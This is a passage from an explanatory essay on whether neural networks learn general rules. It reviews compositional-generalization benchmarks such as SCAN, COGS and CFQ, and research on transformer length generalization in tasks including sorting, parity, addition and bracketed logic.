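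| Command | Correct actions | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| walk | WALK | yes |
| walk twice | WALK WALK | yes |
| jump | JUMP | yes |
| jump twice | JUMP JUMP | no |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP | no |

Once a learner has worked out from "walk twice" and "run twice" that "twice" means doing something two times, it only needs to learn that "jump" means JUMP to understand "jump twice".

Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and were the usual design for language tasks before transformers. The networks started from nothing, so SCAN was all they knew. These were the best scores for each way of dividing the commands:

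| Held-out commands | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8 |
| Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3 |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8 |
| Combinations with "jump" | 1.2 |

The networks appeared to have learned the rules when tested on the random fifth of the commands. One network still got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands. But in random divisions like these, most held-out commands joined two familiar halves with "and" or "after", so the networks rarely had to do anything very new.

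The contrast between "turn left" and "jump" is more revealing, because the same rules apply to both commands. In the training data, the action LTURN also appeared in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks saw how it fits among other actions, whereas JUMP appeared only as the answer to "jump". A learner with general rules would not have needed those extra examples.

The errors also suggest that the network had not learned a general algorithm. In the "turn left" run that Lake and Baroni examined, all 45 of the network's errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. It could do "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Slips in executing a general algorithm would have been more scattered, and probably more common on the longer command.

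The "jump" test was less clearly fair. The training data fit English, but they fit equally well with a language in which "jump" can only be used alone. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added combinations with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combinations rose to 38.3% with 8 added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The network could learn to combine "jump" with other words, but it needed many examples where one or two should have been enough. *Jump to better conclusions*, a 2018 reply, argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalization, in which case passing it would also be limited evidence of that ability.

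### Hedgehogs and film directors

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses sentences closer to ordinary English, which the model has to translate into logical formulas that state who did what. The training data have 21 kinds of gap, which are combinations that appear only in the test. In one, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), and the test uses it as an object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). This is a lexical gap, where a familiar word appears in a familiar sentence pattern for the first time. In a structural gap, the pattern is new. For example, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training, and the test includes "The cake on the table burned".

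Small transformers and recurrent networks scored 96 to 99% on ordinary test sentences, but averaged only 16 to 35% on sentences with combinations missing from the training data. The networks scored zero or close to it when the missing combinations were structural. Scores also varied a good deal when Kim and Linzen retrained the same network on the same data from a different random starting point. The training examples apparently allowed several ways of handling the missing combinations, and which one a network learned depended on chance.

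Later papers questioned how to interpret both the successes and the failures. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that the lexical gaps only require filling in fixed templates, which a fairly simple heuristic could do. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of how the formulas are written greatly affected scores, so some of the failures may be about notation rather than meaning. Notation can't explain all of them, though. One structural gap involved nesting clauses more deeply than in training ("Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw..."). There, 90.3% of the errors were formulas that stopped too early, and only 0.5% had the right structure with the wrong numbering.

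In SCAN and COGS, researchers chose the gaps by hand. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) instead measured the novelty of a whole test set. Their dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 questions for the model to translate into database queries, and many are about films. The researchers call the basic rules that generate a question its *atoms*, and the ways these fit together its *compounds*. If the training data include "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then "Who produced Inception?" has familiar atoms in a new compound.

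A program divides the questions so that atoms are about equally common in training and test, while compounds differ as much as possible. It measures the difference as

divergence = 1 − Σ *p*<sup>α</sup> *q*<sup>1−α</sup>

where *p* is an item's share of the training set, *q* is its share of the test set, and the sum runs over all items. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The low value means that what matters for a compound is mostly whether it occurs in training at all. A compound that is 20 times rarer in training than in the test still contributes 74% of what it would if it were equally common in both. With α at 0.5, it would contribute 22%.

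Three designs, two of them transformers, scored 97 to 99% when the training and test data were split at random, and 15 to 19% when the divergence of compounds between them was as high as possible, at about 0.7. Accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. Divergence accounted for 81 to 88% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length for only 11 to 22%. A network that had learned the atoms as general rules should have been much less sensitive to which compounds appeared in training.

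### Three abilities under one name

By 2019, researchers were using the word "compositional" for several different things. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, separated them into five, each with its own test. Three matter most here:

- *Systematicity* is the ability to recombine known parts and rules.
- *Productivity* is the ability to handle sequences longer than any in training.
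- *Substitutivity* means that replacing a part with a synonym leaves the output the same.

The task is to edit strings of letters. The command "repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C, and "remove_second A B , C D" drops the second string and gives A B. To test systematicity, the researchers held out four pairs of neighbouring operations from training, including "repeat remove_second", so the model had never seen a command like "repeat remove_second A B , C D" (the answer is A B A B). To test productivity, they trained the model on commands with up to eight operations and tested it on commands with nine or more. To test substitutivity, they invented synonyms for some operations, showed them only in the simplest commands during training, and checked whether swapping in a synonym elsewhere changed the model's output. This last test measures consistency, so a model gets credit even if it gives the same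 wrong answer to both versions of a command.

| Score (%) | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 79 | 85 | 92 |
| Systematicity | 53 | 56 | 72 |
| Productivity | 30 | 31 | 50 |
| Substitutivity | 60 | 58 | 90 |

(A convolutional network processes neighbouring words in small overlapping groups.)

The transformer treated synonyms almost interchangeably but failed half of the longer commands, so the question of whether it was "compositional" has no single answer. Its drop from 92% to 72% is also odd, because the ordinary test already contained many new commands. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that the models learned some common pairs of operations as single units, which works well unless a command contains a pair that never appeared in training. In the terms used for the adding machines, the system may not use the parts that the experimenter sees in a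 problem.

### The same design with different training

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, showed that some of these failures did not occur because the networks' designs made them unable to learn general rules.

In the first test, 25 people studied 14 examples of a made-up language. "Dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. The participants then answered 10 new instructions and got 80.7% right.

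Lake and Baroni then trained a standard transformer on 100,000 small problems of this kind. Every problem had its own randomly generated grammar, so "fep" might mean "three times" in one and name a colour in the next. The network therefore could not rely on memorised meanings and had to work them out each time from the examples in its input. It averaged 82.4% on the test given to people, which used a grammar that did not appear in training. In the best of ten runs, its most likely answer to every question was correct. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, but this is less impressive because its training deliberately included such mistakes at roughly the human rate.

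On SCAN, an ordinary transformer got 99.27% of the held-out "jump" commands wrong. A transformer with the same basic components got 0.22% wrong when its training repeatedly shuffled the meanings of words. Unlike the original data, the shuffled data encouraged the model to treat "jump" and "walk" as the same kind of word. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar effect with pairs of colours and animals.

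A failure after one kind of training is therefore weak evidence of a limit in the design. To show that a design can't learn something, researchers would need a mathematical proof, or at least failures under many kinds of training. One success on the same task is enough to refute the claim, but this method still got every command wrong on SCAN's longer sequences and every sentence wrong on COGS's structural gaps. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new problem resembles the practice problems, even if the answer requires a new combination. A critic could correctly say that they had moved the test inside the range of the training, but people also get years of practice at using new words.

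### Multiplication as a graph

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied whether large language models of the time combined steps by rule. They used multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They drew each solution as a *computation graph*, in which each value is a point, with arrows leading to it from the values used to calculate it.

To compute 7 × 49, the solver starts with the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so the solver writes 3 and carries 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, and adding the 6 gives 34. Putting 34 in front of the 3 gives 343. The longest chain of steps runs from 7 × 9 through the carried 6 and the 34 to the answer. Dziri and colleagues call the length of this chain the *reasoning depth*, and they also measure how many values the solver must track at once. Both grow as the numbers get longer.

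ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time, but accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training it on step-by-step solutions produced the same pattern.

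They concluded that models solve such problems by matching fragments of the graph to fragments seen in training, without learning the general procedure. The most direct evidence is that fragments from correctly solved problems were more common in the training data than fragments from failed ones. To measure this, they took everything used to compute each value the model wrote down and counted how often that exact fragment appeared in the training data. In the example, the fragment behind 34 includes the digits 7, 4 and 9, the 63, the carried 6 and the 28.

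This correlation has another explanation. A system that learned each step from examples would probably carry out well-practised steps more reliably, even if it was following the right procedure. Telling the two explanations apart would require changing how often a fragment appears in training while keeping everything else the same.

GPT-3 was trained on written steps for multiplication, but not for multiplying four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers. When it got these products right, its written steps still contained at least one error 82.3% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with a sound procedure, and the answers must often have come from somewhere other than the steps, much as GPT-4 decoded common words correctly after shifting letters wrongly. However, GPT-3 rarely got problems of unfamiliar sizes right, so the figure describes a small and unusual group of answers.

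Models also often got the first and last digits of a product right even when the full answer was wrong. The last digit of 7 × 49 depends only on 7 × 9, and the first digits depend mostly on the rough size of the two numbers. This resembles how the second adding machine worked, by combining a last digit with an estimate of size. But it doesn't rule out the school method, since the last digit is also the easiest to get right that way.

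The types of error seem to me to count against the fragment-matching account more than for it, at least in part.

Dziri and colleagues distinguished steps done incorrectly from steps done correctly on a wrong earlier value, and found that the second kind was usually more common. They interpret this as a failure to combine steps, but a person who follows the school method and makes one mistake will also produce one wrong step followed by correct steps on wrong numbers. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, small independent errors make the chance of a right answer shrink exponentially as the number of steps grows, as in the shift ciphers. This applies to any imperfect procedure without checking, including a person's calculation by hand.

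### What written steps change

The scores of 55% and 59% came from prompts that gave no worked examples and prescribed no working steps. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products as well as carries and additions, which is a lot to compute in a single pass through the model's layers. Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, so they can turn a graph too deep for one pass into a long series of shallow graphs. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a written solution as a list of the graph's points, each placed after the points it depends on.

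Dziri and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They trained GPT-3 on written steps, and it still failed on larger problems. They inferred that step-by-step solutions could not remove the basic difficulty, but that now looks too strong. GPT-3 had learned by imitating finished solutions. When He and colleagues compared this kind of training with reinforcement learning on tasks that mixed two operations, the imitating model did well on familiar sizes and much worse on larger ones, while the model trained with reinforcement learning held up better. The tasks and models differ from those Dziri and colleagues used in 2023, but the result suggests that some of GPT-3's failure came from how it was trained.

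### Why novelty is hard to certify

The networks trained on SCAN, COGS and CFQ had only the data that the experimenters gave them. But a commercial language model's training data almost certainly include the phrase "jump twice" and sentences in which "hedgehog" is the object of a verb. SCAN and its answers are also on the public web.

Longer combinations help only partly. A test that uses 1,000 common words has 10¹⁵ possible runs of five words. A training text of 15 trillion words can contain at most 1.5% of them, so a run chosen at random is very likely to be new. But there are only a million possible pairs, and the same text could contain each one millions of times, so the model may have seen every neighbouring pair in a new run. If it uses pairs as its units, as Hupkes and colleagues suspected of their networks, the test is easier than it looks.

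Failures on natural text are also hard to interpret. Hupkes and colleagues point out that a model may fail because too little in its training data required it to learn the rule, and may succeed through heuristics or memorisation. They therefore used an artificial language.

### Experiments with controlled training data

Recent experiments avoid this problem by controlling at least the relevant part of the training. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested image generators trained on only some combinations of features such as colour and shape, with each colour and each shape appearing at least once. The number of different combinations in training mattered more than the number of images. When training covered 75% of the colour and shape pairs, the models correctly drew every pair they had not been trained on.

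Language models have given more mixed results. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), small models learned to combine a skill with certain partner skills. They succeeded on the partner examples used in training, but mostly failed on new examples of the same partners and could not combine the skill with partner skills left out of training. A test that reused the training examples would have made this look like a general ability to combine skills.

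Models that can do each step of a task often fail to combine the steps. He and colleagues trained models on single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. They then tested the models on sequences of operations. For example, deleting position 0 from that result and then inserting 5 at position 1 gives [2, 4, 3] and then [2, 5, 4, 3]. Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but helped little with sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The gap was widest on tasks where the model had to work out several branches separately and then merge the results. On these tasks, models trained only on single operations performed them almost perfectly but scored close to zero on the full task.

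Mastering the parts still seems necessary. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used biographies of invented people, so the facts could not have been in any model's earlier training data. The task required combining facts stored during training with new facts in the prompt. Reinforcement learning produced this combined skill only in models that had already mastered each of the two component skills separately.

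*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown puzzles, in which the solver reaches a target by doing arithmetic on a few given numbers. The experimenters excluded whole families of patterns for arranging the operations from this stage of training, and the model recovered them. After training on puzzles with three or four numbers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved nearly 70% of five-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts. However, the model's earlier general training on text may have included similar sums.

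When a combination is known to be missing from all of a model's training data, success on it rules out recall of the whole answer. Success on many such combinations also shows that the model has learned something reusable about each part, though only for the kinds of task tested. For example, an image generator with one rule for colour and a separate rule for shape would draw every pairing of the two correctly, and those rules are a good algorithm for single objects. They would not be enough for a red square next to a blue circle, because the model would also have to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape.

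## Longer inputs when the training data are known

Researchers who train a small network from scratch know how long its training examples were, so they can be sure that any longer test input is new to the network. Hupkes and colleagues called success on such inputs productivity, but most researchers call it *length generalization*. Longer problems ought to distinguish algorithms from heuristics, because the carrying method works for numbers of any length, while the second adding machine soon runs out of room.

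In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) first trained a transformer to count. Given two numbers, such as 2 and 5, it had to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. The training sequences had up to 50 numbers, with the endpoints drawn at random from 0 to 155. The model could then count through 100 numbers almost perfectly. Each step, such as 71 to 72, could appear in training, so only the length was new.

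Counting from one number to another needs three rules: start with the first number, add one each time, and stop at the second number. None of these rules depends on length, so a model that learns them from short sequences can also handle long ones. But when all the training sequences had the same length, models did not generalize at all. Such data also fit a heuristic, such as stopping after a fixed number of steps.

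### Copying and parity

Copying is easy to extend to longer strings if no token appears twice. Suppose the prompt is "a c d b" and the model has just written c. It can find c in the prompt and write the next token, d. A transformer can do this with two attention layers. The first records, at each position, the token just before it. The second finds the position where that recorded token matches the one the model has just written, and copies the token at that position. Researchers call this mechanism an *induction head*, and it works the same way for 5 tokens as for 50. Models that Zhou and colleagues trained on strings of up to 40 tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly.

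The same trick fails if the string uses only two different letters. After writing an a, the model may find twenty a's in the prompt, and it must track its position in the string to pick the right one. Matching the last few letters instead of one helps only until the string is long enough to contain the same run of letters twice. In the experiments, models trained on such strings failed on longer ones.

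Parity is the question of whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. A person would go through the string and switch between "even" and "odd" at every 1. A transformer can't do this in a single pass, because it has a fixed number of layers and the string may need more steps than there are layers. It could instead add up all the 1s at once and then work out whether the total is even. But attention naturally produces averages, and in a string of 1,000 digits, 500 ones and 501 ones give opposite answers but averages of 0.500 and 0.501. The difference between the averages shrinks as strings get longer. Models trained on parity did no better than guessing on strings five or more tokens longer than those in training.

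Occasional execution slips can't explain such a sudden drop. If a model gets 99% of 40-digit strings right and its errors come from those slips, it should get about 98.9% of 45-digit strings right.

### Short programs for transformers

Zhou and colleagues explained these differences with a programming language called RASP, whose operations match what a transformer can do. A line of RASP either applies the same function at every position or gathers information from earlier positions that meet some condition. Programs have no loops or branches, since a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The researchers defined a narrower version, RASP-L, which leaves out operations that seemed hard to learn. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it can't divide a position by two.

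Their conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

1. A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
2. Somebody can write that solution as a short RASP-L program.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

The third condition is meant to rule out heuristics, which a model may learn because they are simpler.

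| Task | Example | Short RASP-L program? | Generalized to longer inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 2, 5 → 2 3 4 5 | yes | yes |
| Most frequent item | a b b c b → b | yes | yes |
| Copying without repeats | a c d b → a c d b | yes | yes |
| Sorting | 4 12 3 7 → 3 4 7 12 | yes | yes |
| Copying with repeats | a b a a b → a b a a b | none found | no |
| Addition | 54 + 37 → 91 | none found | no |
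| Parity | 0 1 1 0 1 → odd | none found | no |

The successes count against Dziri and colleagues' view that transformers match fragments from training and can't learn general procedures. The failures are consistent with that view, but the table suggests that they depend on the task.

Seven tasks is a small sample, and "none found" doesn't mean that no program exists. Computing the shortest program that fits a training set is also probably impossible in practice, so the third condition is hard to check in advance. *How Far Can Transformers Reason* (2024) argues that a large transformer starts out mixing many computations chaotically, so the existence of a short program doesn't mean that training will easily find it.

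### Rewriting the problem

Zhou and colleagues found better evidence for the conjecture by rewriting a hard task so that a simpler program could solve it. For addition, they labelled the columns, so that 54 + 37 = 91 became "a5 b4 + a3 b7 = a9 b1". The model could then match digits by their labels without calculating their positions. In another version, the model also wrote the answer from right to left, as children do, so that each carry depended only on what it had just written.

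With the labels, models could add random numbers longer than those in training, whichever direction they wrote the answer in. The researchers then tried sums such as 381 + 619, where a carry passes through every column. Most models that wrote the answer from right to left added such 50-digit numbers perfectly after training on slightly more than 40 digits. Models that wrote from left to right failed completely when the carries passed through more columns than in training.

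Random sums are a weak test because a heuristic can pass them. An adder that writes digits from left to right has to determine whether a carry will arrive from the columns to the right. The next three columns settle this unless the two digits in each of them add up to nine, which happens once in a thousand cases. An adder that checks only those three columns, and assumes no carry when they don't settle the matter, would get about 98% of random 50-digit sums right. It would fail when a carry had to travel more than three columns, even if the numbers were short. The results don't show that the left-to-right models used this heuristic, but it would produce the same pattern.

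The left-to-right models could learn the harder method. When the researchers made long carries common in the training data, these models also added longer numbers correctly, including those with the longest possible carries.

Parity became learnable when the models wrote down intermediate steps. They went through the 1s in order, writing each 1's label and whether the count so far was even or odd, so each step depended only on the previous one. All the models trained on strings of up to 40 digits then solved strings of 50 digits perfectly. But written steps don't help if they are harder to produce than the answer. When the task was to find the most frequent item, writing steps that seem natural to people made the models worse at longer inputs, and even at giving the final answer.

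In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied when a model can learn to extend its written steps. They proved that with a fixed set of symbols, length generalization is guaranteed only for problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that a fixed number of parallel steps can solve. A transformer that writes out its steps can in principle carry out any computation, so the limit is on what it can reliably learn from short examples. The limit disappears if the supply of labels grows with the problem and the steps have the right format.

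One useful format records changes instead of values. Suppose a variable *x* starts at 0, changes to 1, back to 0, and to 1 again. To read its current value from a list of values, a model has to find the latest entry, which transformers often fail to do in long texts. If the list records changes, the model can count them. Here, *x* has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it is now 1. Kraus and colleagues found that labels and records of changes improved length generalization in small models and helped existing language models when used in prompts.

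Another approach is to change the network. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes models that run the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer problems. These models did better than ordinary transformers on longer copying, parity and addition problems.

### Telling a transformer where it is

A transformer processes all the tokens in its input at once, so most designs add a *position encoding*, a signal that marks each token's place in the sequence. In one common scheme, the model learns a separate list of numbers for each position. If no training input is longer than 50 tokens, training never adjusts the numbers for position 51, and the model may fail on longer inputs even if it has learned a sound procedure.

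Zhou and colleagues avoided this by packing several problems into each training input and shifting them so that every position got some training. Removing position encodings also avoids the problem, but some tasks need them. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, give the example of deciding whether a string made only of a's has an even length. This is simple if the position encodings alternate between odd and even places. Without them, the model must work out whether a large total is even.

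A failure on longer inputs may therefore come from the position encoding, the format or the lack of written steps. It shows that this model, trained this way, did not learn a procedure that works at the new length. As with SCAN, the failure is weak evidence about what transformers can learn from different training.

### Two ways to sort sixteen numbers

Models can also differ when the task, format and training data are the same. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers, usually drawn from 1 to 256. The models had no position encodings and two layers, each with one attention mechanism, or *head*. A single layer is enough for this task.

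Every model reached 100% accuracy on new lists of 16. The models differed only in their starting weights, the random numbers that training then adjusts. The researchers then performed an *ablation*, which means removing or disabling part of a model to see what depends on it. When they disabled attention in the second layer, almost every model either still sorted perfectly or dropped to nearly zero accuracy. They called the first kind single-stage and the second two-stage.

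Two-stage models sorted longer lists almost perfectly, up to the longest possible list, which contains every number from 1 to 256. Single-stage models got worse as the lists grew.

The cause was the size of the gaps between numbers. If *K* different numbers come from the range 1 to *N*, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

(*N* + 1) ÷ (*K* + 1)

When the numbers go up to 256, the average gap between neighboring numbers in sorted order is about 15 for a list of 16, about 4 for a list of 64, and exactly 1 for a list of all 256. In longer lists, a model therefore has to tell apart numbers that are closer together.

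The single-stage models did this badly. At the training length, their attention covered about 3.6 candidates for the next number, and later parts of the network picked the right one. On lists eight times as long, it covered about 8.7. In the two-stage models, the first layer's attention covered about 1.5 candidates at the training length and 3.1 on the longer lists.

Gatmiry and colleagues therefore tried shuffled lists of 16 consecutive numbers, such as 101 to 116. Two-stage models could sort these lists, but single-stage models could not. The lists were no longer than the training lists, but they had the small gaps between numbers that the longest lists have. Random sampling would produce such a list about once in 4 × 10²² tries, and the models saw only about 250 million lists in training, so ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed the fault.

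In the two-stage models, the first layer mostly handled small gaps and the second handled larger ones. To check this, the researchers forced the second layer to attend to a number of their choice, and the model nearly always gave that number as its answer, whatever the gap. Doing the same to the first layer, while leaving its signal to the second unchanged, had some effect at a gap of 1 but almost none by a gap of 20. The first layer also seems to give the second an upper limit, which narrows the range the second has to search. The evidence for this limit is less direct, because part of it comes from an artificial case in which the first layer attends to only one number.

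Small changes to the starting weights determined which kind of model emerged. In one set of 100 models, 26 were two-stage when the weights in both layers started at the same typical size, 0.01. All were two-stage when the second layer's weights were raised to 0.013, and none were when the first layer's were raised to 0.012 instead. The researchers suggest that the layer with larger weights learns faster, so a first layer that starts with larger weights may solve the task before the second becomes useful.

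These results complicate the RASP-L conjecture. Sorting has a one-line program, yet many of these models failed on longer lists. The conjecture requires varied training data, whereas these lists were all the same length and rarely had small gaps. But the two-stage models succeeded after the same training, so the task and the data alone don't determine what a transformer learns.

When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, single-stage models did better than two-stage models on longer lists, so using both layers does not always improve generalization. The two-stage models had trouble when many numbers were close to the smallest, which is rare in short lists and common in long ones. Single-stage models had more trouble with repeated numbers, and which kind of model did better depended on which of these difficulties became more common as lists grew.

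The connection between stages and length also depends on the model's design. When the researchers gave each layer two heads, single-stage models also sorted longer lists. An ablation that shows which layers a model needs therefore doesn't by itself show whether the model will generalize.

Even the two-stage models had not learned an algorithm that sorts every list. Gatmiry and colleagues built lists with one large gap between two neighbouring numbers, and every model failed abruptly once the gap was wide enough. Two-stage models could usually handle wider gaps than the others. Training on longer lists helped with small gaps but made large ones harder, because large gaps became rare in the training data. A model could sort random lists of any possible length and still fail on a short list with a large gap.

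### Programs that count

Huang and colleagues turned part of the RASP-L conjecture into a theorem, using a more precise language called C-RASP (the C stands for counting). Each line of a C-RASP program either counts earlier positions that meet a condition or answers a yes-or-no question, for instance by comparing two counts. This program checks whether a string of a's and b's contains "ab":

1. At each position, count the a's in the place immediately before (0 or 1).
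2. Mark the position if it holds a b and that count is 1.
3. Count the marks so far.
4. At the end of the string, answer yes if there is at least one.

The theorem is about an idealised learner that is given every possible input up to length *n*/2. It picks a transformer that gets all of them right and is close to the simplest that does, judged by measures such as the number of layers and the size of the weights. If the task has a C-RASP program, then once *n* is large enough, the chosen transformer is right on every input up to length *n*.

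The proof works by elimination. The limit on complexity leaves only a finite number of possible procedures, and each wrong one makes its first mistake at some input length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose all those mistakes, only correct procedures remain, but the theorem doesn't specify that length.

Huang and colleagues also proved that some tasks have no C-RASP program, including parity, copying arbitrary strings and adding numbers of any length. Copying is impossible because a program that works by counting summarises the first half of an input in a few counts. A count up to 1,000 takes about 10 bits, while copying a string of 1,000 random a's and b's requires 1,000 bits. Parity needs a separate proof, because a single bit is enough to record whether the count so far is even.

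To test the theory, they trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and measured accuracy on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. The tasks included 17 sets of strings defined by simple patterns. The team found C-RASP programs for 13 of these and proved that the other four have none. Models generalized on the 13 and failed on the four. The researchers chose training settings that gave good results on inputs of up to 100 tokens, so the successes show that transformers can generalize with suitable settings, but not how often they do.

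### How long the training examples must be

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first estimates of the missing length for transformers with one or two layers. They start with two models and any long input, and construct a shorter input on which each model behaves almost as it did on the long one. If the models agree on all short inputs, they must then nearly agree on the long one too. For one layer, training up to a length proportional to the larger of these two quantities is enough:

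2<sup>*p*/γ</sup> and *L*²Δ⁷*S*⁶τ² ÷ ε²

Here *p* is the number of bits of precision, γ the smallest difference between attention scores, *L* the size of the weights, Δ the number of positions after which the position signals repeat, *S* the number of different tokens, τ the distance over which relative position matters, and ε the error allowed. Doubling *S* multiplies the second quantity by 64. These are upper limits, and shorter training inputs may be enough. In the experiments, errors levelled off as test inputs grew, and did so at a lower level when the training inputs were longer.

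Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no such formula can cover every C-RASP program. Even for programs with only two layers, no method can calculate from a program's size a training length that is always sufficient. Such a method would let us decide whether any two programs ever give different outputs, by checking them on every input up to that length. But C-RASP programs can represent polynomial equations, so the same check would show whether any given equation has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians proved long ago that no general method can do that.

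Actual computers round their numbers, and Yang and colleagues did find a limit for transformers that round everywhere to a fixed precision, but it grows exponentially with the size of the model. For example, a transformer with *p* bits of precision can be built to answer yes only to strings with at least 2<sup>*p*</sup> a's. If *p* is 16, this transformer answers no to every string of fewer than 65,536 letters, so testing it on all of those strings would not distinguish it from a model that always answers no.

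Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce a switch at exactly that point. But, as with Block's table, some other procedure always fits the same results, so passing at every tested length can't prove that a model will pass at all lengths. The sorting models show that a model can pass the tests and still fail elsewhere without a contrived switch, because some inputs are rare in both training and testing. Yang and colleagues also point out that success in experiments has always been partial, such as from 40 tokens to 500, and that accuracy eventually drops.

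The exponential limit may be less discouraging than it sounds, because the necessary examples may be long but very repetitive. A string of 65,536 a's, for example, has a very short description. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) measures training strings by their compressed length, and the limit then grows only polynomially.

The number of training examples matters as well. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied transformers with any number of layers and fixed precision. They calculate a length *C* such that two models that agree on every string up to *C* agree on all strings. With random training strings shorter than *C*, their theory gives no assurance about longer ones. At or above *C*, the number of strings needed is proportional to

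1 ÷ (probability of at least *C* successes in *K* tries)

where *K* is the maximum training length and each try succeeds with probability 1/*s*, for an alphabet of *s* letters. The tries stand for letters that move the comparison between the two models a step closer to revealing a difference. Take *C* = 20 and an alphabet of two letters. With training strings of up to 20 letters, the probability is about one in a million. With strings of up to 40, it is 56%, so the guarantee needs about 590,000 times fewer examples. Going beyond 40 can't even halve the number again.

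Success on longer inputs is therefore stronger evidence of an algorithm when the training inputs were long and varied and the test includes difficult cases, such as long carries or crowded lists. Like success on other unseen cases, it rules out stored answers, but it rules out only those heuristics that fail on the kinds of input tested. A system that succeeds on random sums, for example, could still be using the three-column look-ahead.

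### A transformer small enough to read

If the network is simple enough, a proof can cover the lengths that no test reaches. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, designed a transformer with only 280 parameters that evaluates logical expressions such as

((1 or 0) and (not 0))

where 1 means true and 0 means false. It adds 1 for every opening bracket and subtracts 1 for every closing bracket, which shows how deeply each part is nested. It then evaluates the innermost brackets, all at the same time. Here (1 or 0) and (not 0) both become 1, which leaves (1 and 1). A second pass through the same layer turns this into 1, and the model stops because no brackets remain.

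Ito and colleagues first chose the parameters by hand and proved that this version gives the right answer for any valid expression that has all its brackets, however deeply nested. Each pass keeps the value of the expression the same and removes one level of nesting, so an expression with 30 levels takes 30 passes and one with a million levels would take a million.

They then trained the model from random parameters on expressions with one or two levels. The model learned the task in nine of ten training runs. It also learned a similar task with lists of digits in nine of ten runs, and arithmetic in which only the last digit of the answer counts in all ten. The successful models solved all 100 test problems at each depth from 3 to 30 levels. The longest problem had more than 41,000 tokens.

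The proof covers only the version with parameters chosen by hand. The trained models learned exactly the same rule for counting brackets, but their attention parameters often differed from the hand-chosen ones. It should be possible to extend the proof to a trained model by checking ten cases, because an innermost bracket in a logical expression can contain only "not" with one of two values, or "and" or "or" with one of four pairs of values. If the model evaluates all ten correctly and always finds the innermost brackets, the same argument applies at every depth.

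Other transformers did not learn this from the same training. Ito and colleagues tested looped transformers with three kinds of position encoding. On logical expressions, these models got at least 97% right at a depth of 2 but only 50 to 61% at a depth of 3, where guessing would score 50%. Brackets alone evidently don't make it easy for a model to handle deeper expressions.

The small transformer succeeded largely because its designers had built most of the algorithm into it. Its structure required it to find the innermost brackets, work on each one separately and repeat, so it only had to learn the remaining details. The same structure prevents it from handling expressions without brackets and doesn't directly support long addition, where a carry may have to pass through every column.

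## Longer problems given to large language models

Unlike researchers who train their own small networks, testers of commercial language models don't know how long the sums, lists and puzzle solutions in the training data were, so they can't be sure which problems are longer than any in that data. Failures are also harder to interpret, because a model may fail a long problem either because it has no procedure that works at that length or because it has one but makes a mistake in carrying it out.

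One system might attempt a 1,000-move puzzle having memorized the first 100 moves, then guess the rest. Another might follow a correct method but make a wrong move once in 200. The second system would solve the puzzle about 0.7% of the time, so in 25 attempts it would usually score zero, just like the first.

### Four puzzles that grow

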